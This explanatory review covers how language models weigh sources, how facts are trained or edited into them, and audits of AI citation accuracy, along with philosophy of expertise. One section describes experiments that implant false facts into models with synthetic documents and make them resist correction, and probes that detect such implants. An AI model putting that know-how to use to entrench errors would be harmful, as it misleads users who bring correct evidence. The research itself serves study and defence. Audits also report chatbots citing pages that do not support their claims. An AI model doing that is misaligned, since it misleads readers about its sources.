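In an early experiment with weighting, described in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), further training on Wikipedia had virtually no effect on how well the model T5 answered questions, even though Wikipedia contained the answers. A model trained on Wikipedia alone did much worse, probably because there was too little text. Models have changed a great deal since, but the results suggest that a reliable source can't simply replace a broad one.

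To label text, a developer puts the source, such as a web domain, at the start of each document. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect with a simple formula. Without a label, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far, and its probability for the next word is

p(word | text) = Σ p(word | text, f) · p(f | text), summed over the possible sources f

Suppose the next word is the year a bridge opened, and the right year has a probability of 0.9 in encyclopedia text and 0.4 in forum text. If the style so far suggests a 30% chance of an encyclopedia, the right year gets 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.55. With an encyclopedia label, it gets 0.9. (*Steerable by Design* itself uses learned features of meaning instead of source names.)

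Labels help a model tell sources apart, but it still has to learn which ones to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes an early two-stage experiment. In the first stage, statements with one tag were reliable and statements with another were not. In the second, the model read new statements, each with one of the two tags, and absorbed those with the reliable tag more strongly.

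More recent work is closer to ordinary pretraining. *MAPLE* (2026) tested news text at small scale and found that keeping source information during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only when asking the question. The web address probably carried most of the useful information. *JT-Safe* (2025) added source and safety labels to a corpus of 6.2 trillion tokens, which shows that labelling is feasible at that scale. But it also used specialist data and reinforcement learning, so the effect of the labels alone is hard to judge.

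Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on invented documents that asserted a false fact. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared made little difference to whether the model adopted the fact, and consistent repetition mattered more. This suggests that a respected name in the text isn't enough to make a model adopt a fact. The documents carried no reliability labels that the model had learned beforehand, so the study doesn't rule out that such labels could work.

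### Rewarding factual answers

After pretraining, developers often tune a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before tuning. If the people or models judging the pairs favour fluent, confident answers, the tuning can reinforce the model's tendency to make things up.

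Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, label each answer in a preference pair as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, they swap the two. When only one answer is factual, they also train the model to put a larger gap between the two answers' probabilities. Pairs with the same label are trained on as usual. They tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-8B the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%.

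This is a big improvement, but a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model will give the same answer to a reworded question or under pressure. The method also depends on the labels, so training will favour any mistaken view the labeller holds.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes one fact by adjusting a small part of the weights. Methods such as AlphaEdit treat certain layers as a lookup table, where the key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as a bridge, and the value is information about that subject. To correct the year the bridge opened, the method computes the bridge's key and finds a change to the weights that makes this key produce the correct year while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

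A good edit changes whatever follows from the new fact and nothing else. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) calls unintended changes "ripple effects". They can affect other facts about the same subject, as well as apparently unrelated facts whose internal representations lie close by. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. With the editing method AlphaEdit, the model answered correctly on only 21% of the facts that followed logically from an edit. In one test of preservation, AlphaEdit kept all the facts, while an older method, MEMIT, kept only 7%. The benchmark scores only edits that took hold, so the figures for two methods may cover different edits, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns.

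*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents a more recent method that adjusts a fact and its neighbours together and rejects edits that look risky. It is better at spreading wanted changes and protecting other facts, but it cannot guarantee correct results outside the chosen neighbourhood.

Slocum and colleagues compared editing with more thorough training as ways to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The editing method, AlphaEdit, mostly failed to carry the false fact into related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The training used 40,000 varied documents that a language model wrote to be consistent with the false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. After this training, Llama used the false fact in related tasks, and usually kept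 to it even when told that its recent training had been false or when another model argued against it over four turns. Its acceptance was fragile only for false facts that clashed with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

### The risk of entrenching a mistake

The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are also the best evidence for the main objection to training facts into a model. If a county register misprints a bridge's opening year and a developer trains on it thoroughly, the model may defend the wrong year against a reader who has the original records. The same could happen with a government's version of a disputed event. The method of Xu and colleagues carries this risk too. Its teacher never sees the added text, so the student learns to give the same answer even when that text is a valid correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the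 method to protect errors from contrary evidence.

One reply is that leaving the model alone isn't neutral, because pretraining has already given it some version of the fact, possibly just the one that appeared most often. A deliberate choice can at least be reviewed. This is a fair argument for choosing the version carefully, but a weaker one for making the model resistant to correction.

Another reply is to train the model to retain only facts that are settled and don't change. Xu and colleagues restricted their dataset to unchanging facts. This works for the date of a past event, but not for current law or the holder of an office. Somebody also still has to decide which facts are settled.

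A better approach is to train models to change their answers only when the evidence warrants it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for following any passage teaches something different from rewarding it for rejecting misleading ones. It proposes testing each question with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, and counting both warranted and unwarranted changes of answer. This proposal has no results yet, and some models are far from meeting the goal. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a hint shifted two models' answers towards the hinted option even when the prompt stated that the hint's source was right 0% of the time.

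Developers could also look for implanted errors in a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended. A misprinted year is likely to be just as plausible, so this check may miss ordinary mistakes.

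### Updating weights or updating documents

Correcting a document collection usually takes little work. An editor changes the record, the system re-indexes the affected passages, and the next answer can draw on the new text without retraining, as in Lewis and colleagues' test with versions of Wikipedia from different years.

Changing the weights costs more. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per false fact to generate 40,000 documents with Claude Haiku 3.5, or about $16 with the cheaper GPT-4.1 Nano. The more plausible facts needed only 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which would cost $4 to $20 at the Haiku price. If a legislature amended 1,000 provisions, generating 40,000 documents for each at that price would cost $80,000. The developer would then have to train the model and check for side effects, and repeat both steps for the next model. Fully testing one leading model on 2,150 facts costs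 about $500, according to Calderon and colleagues.

Using documents instead requires a search for every question, and the model has to read the passages each time. Training a fact in therefore makes most sense if many people ask about it and it never changes. Documents help most with what the model doesn't know. In *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026), a maintained wiki improved a model's answers about Wikipedia edits made after its training data ended, but not its answers about S&P 500 companies, which it already knew well.

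The two kinds of update can also conflict. Correcting a document leaves the old answer in the weights, and the more firmly training has fixed that answer, the harder it may be for the corrected document to override it.

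## Do the cited pages support the answer?

A citation helps readers only if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that anywhere from about one in eight citations to well over half fail this requirement, depending on the system and the test. Readers seldom notice because most don't open the links.

### Scoring an answer by hand

The basic test for a single statement is called attribution to identified sources, or AIS. A statement passes if a careful reader of the page would agree with it when it is prefaced by "according to this page". The reader must first know what the statement means, so "It cost £12,000" can't be judged until the context makes clear that "it" is Mill Bridge. The reader may not fill gaps from their own knowledge, so a true statement fails if the page doesn't support it.

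Two measures turn such judgements into scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help to support the statement beside them. Suppose a chatbot describes Mill Bridge in five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that help |
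|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1904 | Register | The year 1904 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Ada Cole designed it, and the town hall too | Newspaper; town history | The newspaper credits Cole with the bridge, the history with the town hall | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It cost £12,000 | County accounts; walking guide | The accounts give the sum; the guide only mentions the bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It was the county's first steel bridge | Newspaper | "One of the county's first steel bridges" | No | 0 of 1 |
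| It carries 300 cars a day | None | – | No | – |

Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations contribute to that support, so precision is 67%. Neither of the pages cited for the second statement fully supports it alone, but together they do, so both citations count. The newspaper nearly supports the fourth statement, but the answer dropped the words "one of". Under the usual rule, a citation gets no credit unless the statement is fully supported, so this one doesn't count.

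A chatbot can raise both scores by being less informative. Without the last two statements, recall would be 100% and precision 80%. The scores also ignore sources that the answer should have cited. *DeepTRACE*, a method for auditing research agents, therefore uses two grids, one for the sources that an answer cites for each statement and one for the sources that support it. If the newspaper gave the traffic figure, comparing the grids would expose the missing citation. (This is not the "recall" of Saxena and colleagues, who worked from a reference list of correct citations.)

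### How reliable are automatic judges?

The largest audits cover hundreds of thousands of citations, far too many for people to read, so researchers use a second language model to judge whether the cited pages support the answer.

These judges make mistakes. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) mentions a 2024 test in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve it the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "supported" and "not supported", so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict.

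Newer judges agree with people more often, at least on some material. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the majority view of three people on 200 samples for each kind of judgement. They report Cohen's kappa values between 0.79 and 0.88. Kappa is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of cases.

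Even a fairly good judge distorts the totals. Suppose it misjudges 10% of the citations that support their statements and 10% of those that don't. If 90% of a system's citations support their statements, the measured rate will be 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82%. For a system with a true rate of 60%, it will be 58%. The better system still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. The rankings in the audits below therefore deserve more confidence than the exact percentages, provided the judge has the same error rates for every system.

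### Working links, missing facts

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write research reports with citations. A program split the reports into claims, matched each claim with its citations, checked whether the links worked and fetched the cited pages. A judge model then assessed whether each page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The researchers call this last score factual accuracy, but a false claim can still score well if the cited page makes the same error.

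The table gives the results for eight of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 91 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 84 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99 | 87 | 39 |
| OSS-120B | 84 | 69 | 24 |

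Readers who open a few links will nearly always find sensible pages, but they will learn little about whether those pages support the claims. Newer versions did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors. All three companies have since released stronger models.

Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits. Support fell as the limit rose:

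| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The drop is 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. But at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every limit. Onweller and colleagues suspect that as the models have more material to combine, they start to attach facts to the wrong pages.

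The scoring rule is another possible explanation. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model that has read more writes longer paragraphs and still cites once at the end of each, its score will fall, even if every citation supports the sentence it follows. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The samples also look small. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the shares of questions that produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model. The steep decline for GPT-5.4 is hard to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain.

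### Three ways for a real page to mislead

Seo and colleagues built a much larger collection, CITETRACE. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, choosing subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, where answers need expertise and companies have an interest in shaping them. In March and April 2026, ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered every question. Their 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could check 761,495 of these against the text of the cited page.

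The judge scored every citation from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. Alignment concerns the purpose of the page, and a citation can fail on it, such as when an answer to a factual question cites an advertisement. Suitability concerns the type of source, so a personal blog may be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Fidelity is the closest of the three to whether the page supports the answer, and it has intermediate levels for sentences that drop a qualification from the page or reverse its meaning.

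Of the citations, 5.1% failed on alignment, 27.1% on suitability and 30.6% on fidelity. Most of the fidelity failures, 24.5% of all citations, received the judge's lowest score, which means that the page offered no basis for the claim. A citation that failed on one dimension was no more likely to fail on the others. If the three kinds of failure are unrelated, 0.051 · 0.306 · 0.271, or 0.42%, of citations should fail on all three, which is the share the researchers found. Testing only whether pages support the claims would therefore miss most of the citations to unsuitable pages.

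GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in 8.0% of cases, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku, but its sentences failed on fidelity in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.3% for Claude Haiku. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but it may only be a coincidence among five companies, since nothing in the study's design shows that improving one dimension makes the other worse. One of their own comparisons suggests that fidelity can improve with little change in suitability. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity in 18.0% of cases and its ordinary model in 34.1%, though both use the same search system and their suitability rates differed by less than two points. The search system seems to largely determine which pages are available, and the model can then represent them more or less accurately.

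The failures add up over a whole answer. One Claude Sonnet model failed on fidelity in only 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure. Counting all three dimensions, between 71% and 96% of a model's answers had at least one bad citation. (The paper's abstract expresses the upper figure as a share of users, but the researchers counted answers.)

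In CITETRACE, fidelity failures were slightly less common in answers with more than 20 citations (28.2%) than in answers with five or fewer (33.7%), which suggests that the number of citations isn't the problem. This doesn't contradict the experiment with tool calls, because an agent can search a lot and cite little.

More than a third of the citations pointed to pages the researchers could not collect, most often on forums and blogs, which block automated visitors. Seo and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds. That is reasonable for suitability, but a forum page may well contain the claim it is cited for, so the true fidelity rate could be higher or lower. Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of links led to no page. One pointed to an official US climate assessment on a government site that had closed months earlier. That document was real, unlike the invented court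 cases that some lawyers have cited in filings.

In another case, someone asked about vitamin A in fish oil. All ten models reached the same conclusion, and a reader could not have told from the wording which answers to rely on. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation was faithful to the page, whereas Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and were unfaithful to them in 80% to 100% of cases.

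### Journalists check the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the assistants the same 30 news questions. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

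They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. A sourcing problem could be a claim the cited page didn't support, a reference nobody could verify, or the lack of any source.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini named Radio France as its source but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The Radio France programme it drew on was satire, which Gemini presented as fact.

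The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems in its results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The judges had a stake in the results, since they were rating how chatbots used their own employers' work and the EBU was pressing for regulation. But their criteria were explicit, and some errors, such as a link to the wrong newspaper, don't depend on who is judging.

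The EBU (2025) hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. When it called for rules on AI and news at a UN event in Geneva in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the figures from October 2025. The assistants have changed a lot since then, so these figures are best read as a record of mid-2025.

Error rates also vary with the task. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search engines for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*. According to eWeek, more than 60% of the responses contained wrong or misleading citations, with rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Perplexity's 37% is more than twice the share of its answers in which the EBU's journalists found significant sourcing problems.

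### Did the model use the page?

Auditors can judge whether a cited page supports an answer by reading only the page and the answer, but they need an experiment to find out whether the citation is also faithful.

The simplest test of whether a document influenced the answer is to remove it and run the model again. Suppose the document is a register that gives the bridge's opening year. If removing it drops the probability of "1904" from 95% to 20%, the register mattered. If the probability drops only to 93%, the register may have contributed little. But another document, such as a newspaper, may also give 1904, in which case removing either one alone changes almost nothing. The model may also supply the year from memory once the register is gone, even if it relied on the register the first time.

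Researchers can instead change a fact in the document, as in *Cited but Unused*. In October 2026, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, reported a careful version of this test. They kept only questions that a model answered in the expected way from memory. They then showed it a passage that agreed with its answer and an almost identical passage with a different answer, such as Rome in place of Paris. To find out whether the content of the passage mattered or just its presence, they added passages with the words shuffled, paraphrases, unrelated text, and mixed evidence for both answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on 113 questions were:

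| Passage | Answer from memory | Answer from the altered passage | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Conflicts with memory | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| Conflicts, paraphrased | 35% | 65% | 1% |
| Conflicts, words shuffled | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Unrelated | 88% | 7% | 4% |
| Evidence for both answers | 65% | 7% | 28% |

In the first row, memory and passage agree, so we can't tell which one the model used. In the second row, where they conflict, Llama usually followed the passage but answered from memory in nearly a third of cases. On a second set of questions, the same model followed the passage 94% of the time. A single figure for how much a model relies on its documents would therefore be misleading.

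Yu and colleagues note that the swap shows whether a model follows evidence after the evidence changes, but does not prove that the model used the passage in the original case, when memory and passage agreed. A model might answer "Paris" from memory and use the passage only when it contains something unfamiliar.

The study also compared the model's internal activations when a passage agreed with its memory and when it conflicted. The size of the difference was a good predictor of which answer the model would choose. Given one question where Llama followed the passage and one where it kept to memory, this measure identified which was which 96% of the time. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers did better, at 99%, but that is close to just checking which answer the model gives.

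The direction of the difference predicted choices less well but was more useful for changing them. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, pushing the activations along this direction changed 215 of 1,000 choices, and the model still answered 97% of questions correctly when passage and memory agreed. The measure did no better than chance at identifying whether a text was in OLMo-2's training data, although the test was too small to rule out a weak signal.

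The models in the behavioural tests all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot inspect the activations of commercial systems. Someone who supplies their own documents can still use the cruder method of changing a year in a copy and asking again.

### What readers do with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that participants reported more trust in a commercial chatbot's answers when they had citations, even random ones. The answers had no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were relevant while others were random.

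People who checked the citations reported less trust. This could be because they found that some citations were irrelevant, or because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues recorded who checked rather than assigning people to check, so either explanation is possible.

Extra attention doesn't seem to be enough for readers to spot bad references. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who saw references spent longer on their first search task than those who saw none. Yet the study found no evidence that invalid references in that task lowered trust, either in the answer or over the whole experiment. It may have missed a small effect, but participants clearly weren't catching invalid references in large numbers.

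Survey estimates of how often people open the links vary widely. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all people surveyed in 27 countries and regions said they always or often click through to the original news source from a chatbot, against 19% from a search engine. However, only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news at all. Among these users, who are unusually interested in news, the figure was 42%, according to Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of people who had seen an AI-written answer in their search results said they always or often clicked its links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a UK survey for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through.

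All of these figures are self-reported, and people may remember being more diligent than they were. People who click a source also aren't necessarily checking the answer. Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 51% said they wanted more detail and 44% wanted to verify the facts, a figure The Decoder took from the institute's chart. Chatbot users were still more likely to give verification as a reason than people who clicked from search engines or social media.

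Most users are satisfied without checking. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, in a survey of nine countries, 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. Only 21% said they used AI because its information was more reliable than other sources, while 64% named speed and ease as their main reason. Opening every cited page uses up much of the time the chatbot saved. Unchecked errors also harm the cited publishers. In BBC research that the EBU quotes, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

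## What makes a source authoritative, and who decides?

A page can support an answer word for word and still be a poor source. More than a quarter of the citations that Seo and colleagues audited were to unsuitable sources. To do better, a system needs a way to recognise authoritative sources, but its developers can't check every claim about medicine or treaty law themselves. They therefore face the old philosophical problem of how someone without expertise can judge people who have it or claim to.

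### Judging experts from the outside

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether Mill Bridge can carry heavy lorries:

| Evidence | What the novice might notice | Why it can mislead |
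|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One engineer answers every objection, the other doesn't | A practised debater can look better informed |
| Agreement | Most other engineers side with one of them | They may all be repeating the same report |
| Appraisals by other experts | Degrees, licences, the opinion of colleagues | The whole profession may share a bias |
| Interests | One engineer works for a haulage company | Both may have something to gain |
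| Track record | One was right about other bridges | A novice can seldom look up the record |

Interests are often the easiest of these to find out, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

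Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but someone who can't judge claims in a field seems unable to tell whether an expert's past claims were right either. His answer is that a novice may later be able to check a claim that they can't check now. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right evidently knows something, and can then vouch for students and colleagues. This method works well for eclipses and car repairs, but less well for questions that no later event settles, such as why a government fell.

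Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these criteria but argues that applying them well takes the expertise that novices lack. For example, many people know that climate scientists agree about warming, so those who reject the consensus tend to attack its independence and call it groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, since a biologist who didn't accept the theory of evolution partly on trust would be a worse biologist. Levy concludes that the criteria mostly extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones, which helps only those who started with good sources. The objection has less force against records that anyone can check, but it applies directly to software. A system that rates new sources by their resemblance to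 trusted ones, or by links from them, will repeat any mistake in the original choice of sources.

### Authority depends on the claim

*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* points out that expertise is limited to particular subjects and differs from a reputation for expertise. The same is true of institutions. A transport ministry is the best source for what it decreed and when that took effect. It is a weaker source for whether the decree reduced accidents, because others may handle the necessary data and comparisons better and the ministry has an interest in the result. A political party's website is authoritative about the party's position on a tax but a poor source for the tax's effects.

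A single score for each source can't separate the source's reliability from the likelihood that a particular claim is true. The US armed forces grade intelligence on both. The source gets a grade from A to E based on its history, or F if there is too little history to judge. The information gets a grade from 1 to 5 based on how likely it is to be true, or 6 if nobody can tell. A report from a dependable informant can therefore still be graded improbable.

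### Choosing sources in advance

The simplest way to control quality is a curated collection. Editors choose the documents, and the system retrieves only from those. A legal publisher might include only statutes and judgments, for example. The editors know exactly what the system can cite, but the system can't answer questions that the collection doesn't cover, and someone has to keep the documents up to date.

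Wikipedia combines a general rule with a list of rated sources. Under its verifiability policy, an editor who adds material has the burden of citing a reliable source that directly supports it. For years the policy described the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth", which some people took to mean that Wikipedia didn't care about truth. Editors reject that reading in the Wikipedia essay "Verifiable but not false". Requiring citations makes sense because contributors are mostly anonymous, and other editors can check a citation but not a stranger's knowledge.

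Editors of the English Wikipedia set up its perennial sources list in 2018 to avoid repeating the same arguments about which sources are reliable. The list has five grades, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted", which are neither advance approval nor absolute bans. A source's grade can vary by subject and by period. Editors rate the *New York Post* higher on entertainment than on other topics. The technology site CNET counts as generally reliable until October 2020, when a new owner took over, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

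English Wikipedia editors rate sources in public debates and archive them for anyone to read. In 2024, 120 editors debated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, for two months. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but still accepted its database of hate symbols as evidence that a symbol exists. The ADL and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected, even though the reasons for the decision were public. Other language editions decide for themselves, and the Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media.

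Search engines handle far more pages than editors could rate, so they have traditionally used links as a substitute for editors' judgement. In the basic method, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 6 and three links gives 2 to each linked page, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. A link from a prominent page therefore counts for more than one from an obscure page. Modern engines add many other signals. But links measure attention, and people also link to pages they want to mock. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) notes that automated fact-checkers often treat a high search position as a sign of credibility, although nothing guarantees that highly ranked pages are accurate.

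AI search engines don't seem to rely mainly on conventional website ratings when they use sources. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, put 614 queries to four Chinese platforms, including DeepSeek and Qwen. They combined two standard search-engine ratings of websites into one score and tested how well it predicted outcomes such as how much of a cited page's content an answer used. The score was not the best predictor of any outcome, and how well the content matched the question was among the factors that mattered more. The researchers work for a search-optimisation company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

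### Rating the outlet

Another approach is to investigate the publisher. Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organisation, publishes ratings of news outlets with background checks written by volunteers. Each check describes who owns and funds the outlet, its political leaning and any claims that fact-checkers have found false, so readers can examine the reasons as well as the rating.

Nichols and colleagues tested whether language models could write such checks for 200 outlets. They collected 21,921 web documents about the outlets' funding, ownership and reputation. The model first wrote a check from memory. A search then found relevant documents, a second model extracted passages from them, and the first model revised its draft after each passage. They scored each result by breaking the volunteers' version into single facts and counting how many also appeared in the model's version.

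The best model, GPT-4o-mini, recovered 29.9% of the facts with the documents and 28.3% without them. GPT-5-mini rose from 24.8% to 27.8% with the documents, and it contradicted the volunteers' facts less often than the other models, at about 5%. These are small or older models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The scoring also gives no credit for true facts that the volunteers left out. Even so, the documents helped surprisingly little, and a check that misses 70% of the known facts about an outlet could easily miss an important one.

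### Working out trust from agreement

A truth-discovery algorithm needs no list. It looks at what many sources claim and estimates two things together: which claims are true and which sources are reliable. A simple version works like this:

1. Give every source a trust of 1.
2. For each question, add up the trust of the sources behind each answer and divide by the total trust of all the sources that answered. This is the answer's score.
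3. Set each source's trust to the average score of its answers.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three sources describe Mill Bridge:

| Question | Register | Newspaper | Walking guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year opened | 1904 | 1905 | 1906 |
| Designer | Cole | Cole | Cobb |
| Cost | £12,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 |

In the first round, the three years tie at 0.33. Cole and £12,000 each have two sources out of three and score 0.67, while Cobb and £10,000 score 0.33. The register's trust becomes the average of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, which is 0.56. The newspaper and the guide each get 0.44.

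In the second round, the total trust is 1.44. The year 1904 now scores 0.56/1.44, or 0.38, and the other two years score 0.31 each. The register's trust rises to 0.59, while the others stay at about 0.44. The algorithm has broken the tie in favour of 1904 because the register, which gives that year, had support on the other questions.

Now suppose the guide's author had copied all three answers from the newspaper. The year 1905 starts with two sources and a score of 0.67. After one round, the newspaper and the guide each have a trust of 0.78, and the register has 0.56. In the second round, the score of 1905 rises to 0.74 and the register's trust falls to 0.51. Each further round makes 1905 look a little more certain, although the only evidence for it is one newspaper article. If the algorithm ignored the guide, the register and the newspaper would tie in every round, which is the right result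 because these sources alone aren't enough to settle the question.

Goldman uses probability theory to show why a copy adds nothing. Let H be the hypothesis that the bridge opened in 1905, X the fact that the newspaper gives 1905, and Y the fact that the guide does too. The two reports together multiply the odds of H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) · P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

Suppose the newspaper had an 80% chance of printing 1905 if that was the right year and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The first fraction is then 4, which turns even odds into 4 to 1, or 80%. A guide with the same accuracy and its own evidence would contribute another factor of 4, raising the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the guide's author copies whatever the newspaper prints, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and the probability that 1905 is right stays at 80%. The same holds if the author copies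 the newspaper only 40% of the time, as long as true and false dates are equally likely to be copied. An author who checks the newspaper against the plaque on the bridge and drops the dates that don't match does add evidence.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A possible exception is a copyist who chooses well, such as a local historian who compares several sources and then copies one throughout. The historian's choice is some evidence that the source is good, but most copying on the web involves no such care.

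More elaborate algorithms look for copying and discount it. Shared mistakes are the best clue, because careful sources will agree on the right answers anyway, while two sources that misspell a name in the same way probably have a common origin. However, the algorithm must first estimate which answers are mistakes, and dozens of sites rewriting one press release in different words may have no mistakes in common.

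### A public service tests both approaches

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares a curated collection with open web search in a setting where the choice of sources was politically sensitive. The setting was Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The government funds the service but has no editorial control over it. Evrópuvefur was about to relaunch before a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

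The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models, mainly a Pro version, answer each one twice. In one mode, the model worked from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages. Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers and flagged individual sources they thought unfit. The paper calls these reviewers domain experts, but they were students in the social sciences, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with a background in European affairs.

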